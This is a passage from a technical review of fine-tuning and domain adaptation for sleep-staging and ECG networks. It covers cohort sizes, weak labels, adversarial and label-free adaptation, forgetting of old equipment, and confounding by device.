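Two further precautions apply to wearable devices. Waters and Clifford trained on at most two nights per person so that volunteers with many recordings would not dominate. *Learning the relative composition of EEG signals using pairwise relative shift pretraining* (2025) describes fine-tuning on nine people who wore a 12-channel ear recorder. The researchers added random noise to randomly chosen channels during training to prepare the network for electrodes with poor skin contact.

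The values below are starting points for a cohort of one or two dozen people.

| Setting | Starting point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Layers to update | All layers, compared with the output and sequence layers only | The two were within a point of each other in accuracy for Phan and colleagues, and both beat training from scratch |
| Output layer only | Use as a baseline | It failed on the eye channel and on the forehead sensor, but was often enough for DeepSleepNet+ between scalp channels |
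| Different number of channels | Replace the layers that depend on it, then train the whole network | Freezing the rest gave Olesen and colleagues an F1 of 0.642, against 0.682 |
| Learning rate, pretrained layers | 0.0001 with Adam, and one or two lower values | A higher rate can overwrite the pretrained weights |
| Learning rate, new layers | About five times higher, after one or two passes with the rest frozen | Hong and colleagues used 0.0005 against 0.0001; a shared rate may have caused the 22.8-point collapse |
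| Length of training | At most ten passes, stopping after 50 steps without improvement | Longer training fits the habits of a few patients |
| Validation group | About four people in 20, none of them in the training or test groups | Nights from the same person resemble each other, so accuracy on them would keep rising |
| Nights per person | At most two for training | Prevents a few volunteers from dominating |
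| Foundation model | Try it both frozen and fully fine-tuned | Full fine-tuning helped Dou and colleagues on all five changed montages, but lost over a point in 28 of 109 tests by Kokate and colleagues |
| Unreliable electrode contact | Add noise to random channels during training | The network learns not to depend on any one electrode |
| Final choice | Cross-validation within the cohort, with a separate group for the final test | No choice of layers won in every study |

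## How many labelled patients are needed, and what can be done with none

How many labelled people fine-tuning needs depends mostly on how much the new signal differs from the old one. Two sleep-staging studies measured this by fine-tuning the same network on groups of different sizes.

### Two experiments on cohort size

Phan and colleagues set aside a random quarter of each target cohort for testing and fine-tuned all layers of their networks on the rest, using one EEG and one eye channel. They started with one person, added two more in each round, and recorded test accuracy over 500 training steps. SeqSleepNet+ improved clearly as the group grew, while DeepSleepNet+ changed little except on the ear strip. The researchers link this to which layers each network has to retrain. In their account, feature layers retrained on only a few people fit those people too closely, and learning features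 that work for everyone takes more people. They suggest that 11 to 13 people are enough.

They present that figure as speculation, and the experiment supports it only loosely. The ear-strip cohort had 12 people, which left nine for fine-tuning after a quarter were set aside, and the curve for the hardest case stopped before 11 people. The estimate therefore rests mainly on the 20 young Sleep-EDF volunteers, whose EEG channel differed only slightly from the Montreal one.

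Van Der Aar and colleagues fine-tuned TinySleepNet on 6, 12 or 24 people with sleep apnoea or insomnia, and on at most 18 people with REM sleep behaviour disorder. The table gives the mean kappa.

| Patients and channel | No fine-tuning | 6 people | 12 people | 24 people (18 for REM sleep behaviour disorder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnoea, F3-F4 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Insomnia, F3-F4 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
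| REM sleep behaviour disorder, F3-F4 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sleep apnoea, F3-M2 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Insomnia, F3-M2 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| REM sleep behaviour disorder, F3-M2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

On F3-F4, the first six people brought most of the gain. In sleep apnoea, for example, they accounted for 0.12 of the total 0.17. Doubling the group from 12 to 24 still added a statistically significant 0.03 there, so performance was still improving. Training from scratch took 48 people to reach the same 0.70. On F3-M2, the channel the network was first trained on, group size made no significant difference.

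Adding labelled people can help the patients whom the network stages worst even when mean kappa barely changes. In REM sleep behaviour disorder on F3-M2, going from 6 to 18 people raised mean kappa by only 0.02, but the number of patients with a kappa above 0.6 rose from 16 to 20 of the 22.

Twelve people is therefore a reasonable first target when only the derivation changes. A device as unusual as the ear strip probably needs more, and neither experiment shows how many.

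### Why small groups overfit sooner

When Van Der Aar and colleagues fine-tuned their network, the loss on the validation patients reached its lowest point after 5 to 35 training iterations and then rose. It rose faster when they fine-tuned on fewer people. Training from scratch took at least 80 iterations to reach its best point.

Accuracy, by contrast, peaked early and then levelled off or slipped slightly. Accuracy and loss can diverge because accuracy depends only on which stage the network rates most probable, while the loss also depends on how confident the network is. If the network chooses the wrong stage and further training lowers the correct stage's probability from 0.1 to 0.01, accuracy stays the same, but the loss for that example doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. An overfitted network can therefore keep its accuracy for a while as it becomes much more confident in its mistakes.

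The researchers fine-tuned all layers at a learning rate of 0.00001, a tenth of the pretraining rate. Higher rates led to faster overfitting and lower accuracy. Freezing more of the convolutional layers also sped up overfitting, which is surprising because layers are often frozen to prevent it.

### The labels that the headline number leaves out

The validation patients need labels too. In sleep apnoea and insomnia, Van Der Aar and colleagues used six people to decide when to stop training, so fine-tuning on six people took 12 labelled nights and fine-tuning on 24 took 30. At two hours a night, that is 24 and 60 hours of scoring. In REM sleep behaviour disorder they had only two people available for validation, which is too few to choose the stopping point reliably. They had also used separate labelled recordings from the same databases to choose the learning rate and which layers to retrain.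 The final test needs more labelled patients, unless cross-validation rotates everyone through training, validation and testing.

Some recordings will also fail. In *The evaluation of a novel single-lead biopotential device for home sleep testing*, Massie, Vits and colleagues (2024) recruited 133 patients to test a forehead sensor and ended up with 106, mostly because of unstable Bluetooth connections. That is a loss of 20%, compared with 40% for the ear strip. At those rates, a researcher would have to recruit 38 to 50 people to get 30 usable nights. Massie and colleagues fine-tuned on about 95 patients at a time and reached a kappa of 0.70, but they used everyone they had, so the result doesn't show whether a smaller group would have been enough.

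Fine-tuning on a few patients can still require many nights of labelled recordings. In *Longitudinal cardiorespiratory wearable sleep staging in the home*, Davidson, Carter and colleagues (2026) took a network trained on more than 10,000 laboratory recordings to stage sleep from heartbeat and breathing, and adapted it to an adhesive chest patch. Fine-tuning on ten people with insomnia and depressive symptoms, plus two for validation, raised kappa from 0.554 to 0.679 for four classes (N1 and N2 count as one). These 12 people contributed seven to nine nights each, about 97 in total, which would take nearly 200 hours to score at two hours per night.

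Some of that gain may be unrelated to the patch. One scorer labelled every night from a home device with a single forehead EEG electrode and marked 35% of the epochs as N3, compared with 19% in the Dutch volunteers whose recordings trained TinySleepNet. Before fine-tuning, the network found only about 40% of the N3 epochs. Fine-tuning could have raised agreement partly by teaching the network how often this scorer used the N3 label in these patients.

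### Whom to label

In Phan and colleagues' third cohort, 22 people aged 18 to 79 with mild difficulty falling asleep, adding people to the fine-tuning group sometimes lowered test accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the range of ages. Sleep changes with age, so adding someone much older or younger than the test group can reduce accuracy. The effect is plausible in a small cohort, where one person may supply a fifth of the training data. In a source dataset of hundreds of people, the same variety is an advantage.

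The labelled people should resemble the people who will use the device. In *Wearable Sleep-Stage Classification*, Hossain and Kshirsagar fine-tuned a network separately for subgroups of a 100-person cohort, defined by age, sex and severity of sleep apnoea, and 35 of the 37 resulting models outperformed the general model. The subgroups were small, so the individual gains are uncertain, but the pattern is consistent. If the device has to serve a wide range of patients, the training, validation and test groups should each contain that range. *Optimizing automated sleep stage scoring of 5-s mini-epochs* describes doing this for age, sex and narcolepsy when dividing recordings 80/10/10.

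In that study, the scorers labelled two 20-minute segments from each recording instead of the whole night. Neighbouring epochs resemble each other, so for the same scoring time, a network probably learns more from short pieces from many people than from full nights from a few. The pieces have to cover all the sleep stages, and a network that takes ten minutes of context needs each piece to be at least that long.

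Poor recordings also belong in the cohort if the device will produce them in use. Massie and colleagues handled epochs with bad electrode contact or a dropped connection by setting the input to zero and adding a sixth label, "Invalid". This let the network learn to recognise such epochs and kept the night's epochs in sequence.

Phan and Mikkelsen point out that a network trained on one scorer's labels becomes a "digital twin" of that scorer, so a clinician elsewhere will disagree with its labels about as often as with a human colleague's. Dividing the nights among several scorers makes the network less dependent on any one of them, though each label still reflects only one person's judgement.

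### When a large cohort is still too small

*Deep learning to predict left ventricular hypertrophy from the electrocardiogram* (Naderi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) used far more labelled people than most device studies. The researchers trained a network to predict left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, on ECGs from 48,835 UK Biobank volunteers, using heart mass measured by magnetic resonance imaging as the label. They then fine-tuned it on a German population study, the Study of Health in Pomerania, with 60% of its 1,423 participants for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They unfroze the network in stages, starting with the output layers, and added small random crops, noise and amplitude changes to the training ECGs.

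The AUROC was 0.97 in the UK Biobank and 0.78 in Pomerania (interval 0.69 to 0.88). Only 83 of the Pomeranian participants had the condition, so about 50 were available for training and about 17 for testing.

The labels were also defined differently in the two studies. The British image analysis excluded the papillary muscles (small muscles inside the heart chamber), while the German one included them, which probably contributes to the higher rate of hypertrophy in Pomerania (5.8% against 1.5%). The German participants were also 13 years younger on average, and their ECGs were recorded differently. The published comparison doesn't include scores for the network before fine-tuning or for a network trained only on the German data, so it can't show how much fine-tuning helped or how much of the loss in performance came from the equipment.

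### Cheap labels from routine notes

Hospitals already hold many rough labels. In *Leveraging ECG foundation models in critical care*, Galanty, Hulleman and colleagues (2026) tested whether nurses' notes could replace expert scoring when adapting an ECG foundation model to bedside monitors in intensive care. Nurses at an Amsterdam hospital record each patient's heart rhythm every hour. The researchers matched each note to ten seconds of ECG recorded within a minute of it, which gave them 8,500 labelled pieces from 119 patients at almost no cost.

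The test set started with 600 pieces from other patients, chosen to match the mix of 16 rhythm types in the notes and to include as many patients as possible. Two physicians labelled each piece, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Eight pieces were dropped for poor quality, leaving 592. The table gives the results for atrial fibrillation.

| Data used for fine-tuning | Precision | Recall | F1 |
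|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital ECGs with machine-generated labels (published model) | 0.359 | 0.965 | 0.523 |
| Two public datasets | 0.867 | 0.770 | 0.814 |
| Two public datasets and the nurses' notes | 0.855 | 0.809 | 0.830 |

The notes raised recall by about four points and lowered precision by one. The net gain in F1 was 1.6 points, smaller than the standard deviation between repeated training runs without the notes (2.1 points). The experts confirmed 91% of the pieces of recording that nurses had marked as atrial fibrillation and 77% of those marked as normal (sinus) rhythm. Nurses often round the time to the hour, so some notes probably describe a rhythm that had already changed.

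When Galanty and colleagues also used the nurses' notes as test labels, the gain for atrial fibrillation looked much larger, from 0.743 to 0.829. A network trained on weak labels learns their errors, and a test that uses the same kind of label counts those errors as correct. Weak labels are therefore useful for training, but the test set needs expert labels.

Most of the improvement over the published model came from choosing better public data. The researchers trained the model separately on each of four public datasets and kept the two on which it performed most consistently. On the other two, its F1 for sinus rhythm was only 0.80 and 0.65, which they take as a sign of unreliable labels. They warn that a network can also score well by learning a systematic labelling error, so this check does not catch labels that are consistently wrong.

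### Adapting to one person

If one person will wear a device for months, the network can learn from that person's own recordings. *Personalizing deep learning models for automatic sleep staging* (2018) describes fine-tuning a network on a person's first night and testing it on the second. Accuracy rose by about two points on average, and by more for people whose sleep was hard to stage. The best results came from combining the person's own night with general training on at least 20 other nights.

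One night is very little data, and it leaves nothing to validate on. Epochs held back from the same night resemble the training epochs so closely that the network overfits both at once. Phan, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2020), in *Personalized Automatic Sleep Staging with Single-Night Data*, solved this with a penalty that keeps the new network's outputs close to the old one's. It measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities by their Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Adding the penalty amounts to training on a blended target for each stage c:

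target(c) = (1 − α) · label(c) + α · p_old(c)

Here label(c) is 1 for the scorer's stage and 0 for the others, p_old(c) is the pretrained network's probability, and α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the scorer chose N3, the old network gave N3 0.3, N2 0.6 and N1 0.1, and α is 0.4. The targets are then

N3: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72

N2: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

N1: 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04

The network still learns that the epoch is N3, but it is no longer trained to give N3 a probability of 1. With α = 0 this is ordinary fine-tuning, and with α = 1 the scorer's labels have no effect.

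The researchers adapted SeqSleepNet, pretrained on C4-A1 in the 200 Montreal sleepers, to Fpz-Cz in 75 healthy people with two nights each. Accuracy on the second night averaged 75.1% without adaptation, 77.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and 79.6% with the penalty. A network trained from scratch on more than 60 people from the same dataset reached 79.1%. Adapting to one labelled night can therefore be as accurate for that person as training on a whole cohort, but each new person needs their own labelled night.

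The penalty also removed the need for validation data, because the network no longer overfitted when training continued. Phan and colleagues had suggested the same idea for cohorts, where the validation patients could then be used for training. The penalty depends on the pretrained network being roughly right. It was on Fpz-Cz, but on the ear strip it did worse than guessing, so penalising the new network for departing from its outputs would have pushed the new network towards wrong outputs.

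Personal fine-tuning can help patients too. Van Der Aar and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which fine-tuning raised kappa from 0.45 to 0.56 in 22 people with REM sleep behaviour disorder.

### Updating the normalisation statistics

Some methods need recordings from the new device but no labels at all. Spectrum matching and per-patient re-centring are two that change only the input. A related method changes the numbers stored in the network's normalisation layers. For each filter, such a layer computes

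z = (h − μ) / σ

where h is the filter's output, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over the training data. Suppose a filter had μ = 20 and σ = 10 on the old equipment, and the new device halves every output. An output of 30 on the old device becomes 15 on the new one, and z changes from +1 to −0.5, so the next layer receives a weak signal instead of a strong one. Recalculating the statistics on the new recordings gives μ = 10 and σ = 5, and z is +1 again.

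The update takes one pass through the unlabelled recordings and doesn't require changing any weights. Fan and colleagues, whose work Ahangarkiasari and colleagues summarise, improved sleep staging on new datasets by aligning these statistics. They used one uniform source dataset and clean target recordings, so the result is weak evidence that the method works with bad electrode contact.

The method can correct a shift or a change of scale in each filter separately, but it can't recover a slow wave that was cancelled by subtracting one frontal electrode's signal from another's. The recordings also have to cover enough people. If the statistics come from one patient who has almost no deep sleep, the update will enlarge that patient's ordinary waves until they look like deep sleep.

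### Adversarial alignment

Ahangarkiasari and colleagues used the plausibility of a whole night's predicted sleep stages in place of labels. People usually start and end the night awake, and the stages tend to last a certain time and follow a certain order. A network given a damaged signal often predicts a sequence that breaks these patterns. Experienced scorers had told the researchers that they sometimes ignore a bad channel because using it would give a nonsensical sequence.

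The training alternates between two networks:

1. The original U-Sleep stages clean source recordings, and its weights stay fixed.
2. A copy of U-Sleep stages the damaged recordings. Only its encoder, the half that compresses the signal, can change.
3. A small classifier, the discriminator, receives the stage probabilities for a night and estimates the probability D that the night came from a clean recording. Training improves this estimate.
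4. The program then adjusts the copy's encoder so that D rises for the damaged recordings.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the training ends, here after 50 passes through the data.

In step 4 the program minimises

log(1 − D) + 0.1 · ‖E_new(x) − E_old(x)‖²

The first term falls from −0.1 to −2.3 as D rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The second compares the outputs of the new and old encoders for the same clean recording x, to help the new encoder keep its ability to stage clean signals.

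The encoder could in principle keep the discriminator from telling the recordings' sources apart by producing the same typical night for everyone. To check for this, the researchers calculated kappa between the network's outputs for pairs of unrelated recordings. It averaged about zero, as it should when the recordings are unrelated.

| Simulated fault | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|
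| White noise instead of the EEG channel | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| White noise instead of the eye channel | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Amplifier overload, 20 spikes a second | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Only 1–20 Hz kept | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Only 5–20 Hz kept | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Only 10–20 Hz kept | 0.27 | 0.42 |

The paper reports gains in kappa of 0.03 to 0.29. The 0.29 is for the noisy EEG channel, but the average kappas reported for that channel differ by only 0.19. The gain on recordings with added white noise also disappeared when the researchers repeated U-Sleep's usual preprocessing after adding the noise. For every type of fault, a benchmark designed for that fault did better.

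The method needed several thousand recordings to get good results on the simulated faults. The researchers think this is the main reason it had no significant effect on the real dataset of 120. They want to cut the requirement by a factor of ten, and preferably a hundred. For now, the method suits a device already in wide use better than a new one.

The simulation was also easier than reality in two ways. The reference labels were U-Sleep's own output on the undamaged recordings, so kappa does not measure agreement with a human scorer. The clean and damaged recordings also came from the same datasets, so their nights had the same mix of sleep stages, which may not be true of real patients. The Dutch patients with REM sleep behaviour disorder had less N3 (deep sleep) than the healthy volunteers, and a method that makes the patients' nights resemble the volunteers' would tend to add deep sleep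 that isn't there.

Aligning the two sets of data as a whole can also put an epoch on the wrong side of the boundary between two stages. Gao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic sleep staging of single-channel EEG based on domain adversarial neural networks*, tried to prevent this with two sleep-stage classifiers that start from different random weights and both learn from the labelled source data. If they disagree about a new epoch, it probably lies outside the range of the source data. Their disagreement is the average absolute difference between their probabilities for the five stages. If one gives N2 0.7 and N3 0.3 and the other gives the reverse, the disagreement is (0.4 + 0.4)/5 = 0.16. Training alternates between adjusting the classifiers to increase their disagreement and adjusting the feature layers to reduce it, which moves the new epochs closer to the source epochs of some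 stage.

Across six pairings of three small datasets, this method averaged 71.9% accuracy, against 60.8% for direct transfer. The direct-transfer figure came from a different network, DeepSleepNet, so some of the 11-point gap may come from the network rather than the adaptation. Four other label-free methods with the same feature layers scored between 66.1% and 70.5%, and one of them had a higher macro-F1 than the new method (60.6% against 58.0%). When the source dataset was six young volunteers, the new method detected no N1 sleep in either of the other datasets.

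Studies disagree on how well models can adapt to individuals without labels. *Personalized Sleep Staging Leveraging Source-free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) presents a method that adapts to one new person at a time and doesn't need the source recordings, which hospitals often cannot share. It scored higher on three datasets than methods that adapt to a batch of people. But Lorenzen and colleagues, in a 2024 study of wearable EEG cited by Ahangarkiasari and colleagues, found very little benefit from label-free methods. Labels from the new device seem to explain why Heremans and colleagues, also cited there, saw a larger gain. They combined adversarial training with such labels and raised kappa by 0.11 to 0.22 when moving from hospital to wearable recordings.

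### Labels from a network

When volunteers wear the new device and the standard electrodes on the same night, a broad network such as U-Sleep can stage the standard recording, and its output can serve as the labels for fine-tuning on the new device. Ahangarkiasari and colleagues trained their benchmark models for the overload and filter faults this way, using U-Sleep's labels for the undamaged version of each night's recording, and these models beat adversarial alignment.

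The volunteers still have to wear both sets of equipment, but nobody has to spend two hours scoring each night, so a researcher can record more people. The fine-tuned network will reproduce U-Sleep's mistakes, which matters most for patients whom U-Sleep stages badly. Human scorers should therefore label the nights in the test group.

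## When fine-tuning fails, and the signs of each failure

Fine-tuning usually improves a network that started badly, so comparing scores before and after can hide a failure. On recordings from the electrode strip around the ear, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of DeepSleepNet+ from 38.4% to 58.2%, but an older and much simpler program reached 70.0%. Each failure below shows up in a different comparison, and most of these comparisons need no extra patients.

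### Pretraining adds little

Phan and colleagues fine-tuned both of their networks on the ear-strip recordings of 12 people. They tested on each person once, training on nine of the others and using the remaining two to decide when to stop. They also tried adding an eye channel and a chin channel to the ear signal. These channels came from standard electrodes that the volunteers wore on the same night, so only the results for the ear signal alone measure how well the strip works alone. The fine-tuned figures are for retraining the sequence and output layers with the feature layers frozen.

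| Input | SeqSleepNet+: direct transfer | From scratch | Fine-tuned | DeepSleepNet+: direct transfer | From scratch | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 10.6% | 71.9% | 75.3% | 38.4% | 42.5% | 58.2% |
| Ear and eye | 19.4% | 81.5% | 82.3% | 38.3% | 65.4% | 77.8% |
| Ear, eye and chin | 20.2% | 82.1% | 82.9% | 38.4% | 65.6% | 71.1% |
| Eye, pretrained on eye channels | 24.3% | 81.3% | 82.6% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 77.5% |
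| Eye, pretrained on EEG | 24.1% | 81.3% | 81.9% | 38.9% | 69.1% | 81.7% |

For SeqSleepNet+, pretraining added 3.4 points on the ear signal alone and only 0.8 with all three channels. In a 12-hour recording, 0.8 points is about 12 epochs, or six minutes. The researchers give no interval for the difference, and with 12 people the gain could easily be due to chance. Macro-F1 rose by more, from 67.6% to 72.6%, so pretraining may still have helped with the rarer stages.

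Pretraining helps little if the starting point it provides doesn't suit the new signal, or if the small cohort is enough to train a good network from scratch. Both seem to have been true of SeqSleepNet+. Before fine-tuning, it had a kappa of −0.015 on the ear signal, so the rules it had learned were useless there. With an eye channel added, it reached over 81% accuracy when trained from scratch. Pretraining raised its accuracy by 1.4 points on average across the five rows, compared with 10.9 for DeepSleepNet+, which was much harder to train on so few people.

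To detect this failure, a researcher has to train the same network from scratch on the same people. Direct transfer can give an early warning, but only if the researcher looks at kappa. Judged by accuracy, DeepSleepNet+ transferred to the ear signal far better than SeqSleepNet+ did, 38.4% against 10.6%, but its kappa was only 0.012. It had probably given nearly every epoch the same label. If a network always chooses a stage that fills 38.4% of the recording, its F1 score for that stage is

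2 × 0.384 / (2 × 0.384 + 0.616) = 0.55

and its F1 scores for the other four stages are zero. The macro-F1 is then 11%, very close to the 11.6% that the researchers measured.

The usual remedy is to pretrain on a source channel closer to the new one. On the adhesive trEEGrid, for example, pretraining on all 20 Montreal channels did worse than training from scratch, while pretraining on three chosen channels did slightly better. If no closer source exists, labelling recordings from more people or adding an electrode may be a better use of time.

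### A simpler method does better

A random forest that Mikkelsen and colleagues had built for these recordings reached 70.0% on the ear signal, with a kappa of 0.58, compared with 0.39 for the fine-tuned DeepSleepNet+. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no rules to measurements designed by a person.

Pretraining raised DeepSleepNet+ by 15.7 points on the ear signal, the largest gain in the table, but the network still scored 11.8 points below the random forest. A comparison with training from scratch alone would have missed this shortfall. Phan and colleagues think the network is hard to train on little data partly because it is large and partly because it starts from the raw voltage. A random forest uses measurements already computed from the signal, so it needs fewer examples. With the eye channel added, DeepSleepNet+ reached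 77.8% against 72.0% for the random forest. The researchers caution that their experimental set-up differed from those of earlier studies, so the comparison is approximate.

Simple methods can also outperform neural networks in somewhat larger cohorts. *Patient-wise evaluation of sleep-disorder classifiers on the CAP Sleep Database* (Ifat, Mridul and Bhuiyan, 2026) classified 94 people as healthy sleepers or as members of one of four patient groups, using one brain channel, the ECG and the chin channel. Logistic regression, a method with one weight per measurement and class, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.572 on summary measurements from each sleep stage. A neural network that took images of the signals' frequencies over time reached 0.388, where guessing gives about 0.20. Adding the summary measurements to the network raised its score to 0.574, about the same as logistic regression alone.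 The network was not pretrained, so the result concerns small cohorts in general, not transfer learning.

Running a simple method on the same training and test patients takes little time and should be routine. If it outperforms the fine-tuned network, the researcher can use it, or try a smaller network or one that takes the signal's frequency content as input, as SeqSleepNet+ does.

### Fine-tuning damages good features

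Fine-tuning sometimes damages pretrained features that already suit the new recordings. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how this can happen when the output layer is new and starts from random or zero weights.

The argument works even for a tiny network. Let the inputs be x₁ and x₂, the feature weights b₁ and b₂, and the output weight v, so that

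output = v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Suppose the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and pretraining has found ideal features, b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the output layer only needs v = 2. Suppose also that x₂ happens to be zero in every recording of the small target cohort.

If the features stay frozen, training raises v from 0 to 2, and the network is correct for every patient. If all the weights can change, training raises v and b₁ together until their product is 2. With very small steps, v² and b₁² grow by the same amount, so training stops at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. Meanwhile b₂ stays at 1, because an input that is always zero gives the program no reason to change its weight. The network now computes

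output = 2x₁ + 1.25x₂

The fine-tuned model is perfect on the target cohort, but its response to x₂ is more than a third too low in any later patient. Stopping early doesn't help, because v never exceeds 1.25 during training. Training v alone first helps, because v reaches 2 and no error remains, so further training doesn't change the features.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer linear networks and tested the idea on ten image collections. On test images like those used for fine-tuning, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy and training only the output layer averaged 83%. On images of a different kind, full fine-tuning averaged 59% and training only the output layer averaged 66%. Training the output layer first and then the whole network beat full fine-tuning by 1 point on the familiar images and 10 points on the unfamiliar ones. Full fine-tuning could still do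 better than training only the output layer when the pretrained features were weaker or the two kinds of image were very similar.

This failure is less likely in a sleep-staging network that keeps the same five stages, because it also keeps its trained output layer. It is more likely in a foundation model, which needs a new output layer for each task, and in a network with a new first layer for a different number of channels.

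Kokate and colleagues found that fully fine-tuned EEG models sometimes did worse than frozen ones, and how often this happened depended heavily on the model. Distortion probably explains some of these cases.

- EEGPT lost more than a point in 19 of 24 combinations of task, channel mapping and input route, with an average change of −5.1 points. With its built-in handling of channels, it fell from 53.6% to 34.0% on one set of imagined movements, where guessing gives 25%, and from 35.2% to 19.5% on clinical EEG events, where guessing gives 16.7%.
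- CBraMod improved in 19 of 25 combinations, by 5.9 points on average over all 25. Its one collapse, after per-patient re-centring, ended at the level of guessing.
- BENDR improved by 17 points on average and never lost more than one. Its frozen features were close to useless on most tasks, so fine-tuning had little to damage.

Kokate and colleagues blame the losses on distortion of the pretrained features. They argue that a conflict with an added channel mapping can't explain EEGPT's largest drops, because these occurred when the model used its own method of handling channels. But that method includes a newly trained channel mix, so EEGPT had new layers at both its input and output. The evidence for distortion is also indirect, because they measured accuracy and not the features themselves. They used one learning rate for every model, and too high a rate could produce the same drops. They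 also did not try training the output layer first. The losses occurred even on new people from the same dataset, where Kumar and colleagues would generally expect fine-tuning to do well.

Whichever cause is right, the warning sign is that a frozen network, with only its output layer trained, does better on the validation patients than the fully fine-tuned one. Overfitting to a few patients can produce the same result. In either case, a sensible next step is to train the output layer and any other new layers to convergence, then unfreeze the rest at a lower learning rate. If the frozen network still does better, it is the one to use.

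### The network forgets the old equipment

A hospital that buys new recorders often keeps the old ones in service for years. Fine-tuning on the new recordings changes the weights that the network used for the old ones, and training does not penalise errors on the old equipment. The resulting loss of accuracy on the old equipment is called catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning U-Sleep on the Bern recordings caused this kind of loss on the public datasets.

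Researchers in continual learning, who study networks that learn from one dataset after another, usually measure forgetting by backward transfer. This is the network's score on an earlier dataset at the end of all training minus its score just after it learned that dataset, averaged over the earlier datasets. A negative value means forgetting.

Kiyasseh, Zhu and Clifton (2021), in *A clinical deep learning framework for continually learning from cardiac signals*, trained a network to recognise abnormal heart rhythms in single-lead ECGs. In one experiment, they trained it on the twelve hospital leads one after another. In another, they trained it on three datasets in turn, the last of which came from a chest patch. To reduce forgetting, they used replay, mixing stored recordings from earlier datasets into later training. They stored the quarter of the recordings that were hardest for the network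 to classify, then replayed the half of these with the least certain predictions.

| Sequence | Fine-tuned in turn: AUROC | With replay | Trained on everything at once | Backward transfer without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve leads | 0.687 | 0.731 | 0.730 | −0.041 | −0.011 |
| Three datasets | 0.589 | 0.664 | 0.825 | −0.203 | −0.110 |

Replay recovered all the performance lost by training on one lead after another, but only about a third of the much larger loss across the three datasets, which differed in patients and diagnoses as well as equipment.

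Later work on lead changes found less forgetting. In *Dynamic Prototype Rehearsal for Continual ECG Arrhythmia Detection*, Rahmani, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) divided a public ECG collection into nine training sessions, each with a random subset of the leads. Their replay method reached an average AUROC of 0.72, against 0.70 for the method of Kiyasseh and colleagues, but the difference was within the variation between runs. Backward transfer was slightly positive for every method, including those with poor overall scores. Random subsets can share leads, so later sessions may have reinforced what the network learned earlier. The average score still fluctuated more from session to session than it did when the sessions were in chronological order or added new diagnoses.

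Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Expert Retention from Autonomous Source Inference*, tried to avoid forgetting by never changing old weights. They froze the foundation model ECGFounder and, for each of four ECG sources, trained a separate output layer to classify recordings as normal or abnormal. When a recording's source is unknown, a small second network predicts which output layer to use.

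| Method | Macro-F1 over the four sources |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on one source after another | 0.705 |
| The same, with replay of 256 stored ECGs per source | 0.714 |
| One output layer on the frozen model, trained on one source after another | 0.738 |
| One output layer for all sources pooled | 0.755 |
| Separate output layers, source guessed | 0.778 |
| Separate output layers, source known | 0.792 |

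Backward transfer for full fine-tuning was −0.088, and the small replay store did not improve it. The store held 1.5 to 3% of each source's training ECGs, far less than the quarter that Kiyasseh and colleagues kept. The network that guessed the source was right 81.5% of the time.

The separate output layers have only 2,050 weights each and also beat the pooled layer, probably because the sources differ in how, and how often, their doctors label an ECG abnormal. The experiment therefore tests a change of hospital more than a change of machine. Lu and colleagues also had no reliable patient identifiers, so the same person may appear in both the training and test data.

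A recording's file usually identifies the device that made it, so a hospital can keep the original network for the old recorders and use the fine-tuned one for the new. When one network has to serve both, the researcher can include recordings from the old equipment in every round of fine-tuning. In either case, scoring the original and fine-tuned networks on the same stored recordings from the old equipment shows how much the fine-tuned network has forgotten. *Adaptive Data Compression and Reconstruction for Memory-Bounded EEG Continual Learning* (2026) also uses stored EEG recordings to reduce forgetting, but its network adapts to one new patient after another, not to new equipment.

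### The device predicts the diagnosis

Suppose a hospital gives its new headband to people with suspected sleep apnoea and records healthy volunteers on the old laboratory system. A network trained on both groups can diagnose apnoea by recognising the headband. Its score on new patients from the same hospital will look excellent, but it will fail when healthy people wear the headband. Statisticians call this confounding. Any network that assigns one diagnosis per patient is at risk, while sleep staging is at less risk.

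The best-known demonstration uses chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 images from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Mount Sinai therefore supplied about 91% of the pneumonia images in these two collections and 20% of the others. A program that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every other patient has an AUROC of

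0.91 × 0.80 + ½ · (0.91 × 0.20 + 0.09 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86

The first product is the probability that the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other image does not. The bracket covers pairs from the same hospital, where the program can only guess. The figure on the actual test images was 0.861.

A network trained on images from two hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Within each hospital, its AUROC was much lower than the pooled 0.931, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the National Institutes of Health. Much of the pooled score therefore came from telling the hospitals apart, which a separate network could do for more than 99.9% of images.

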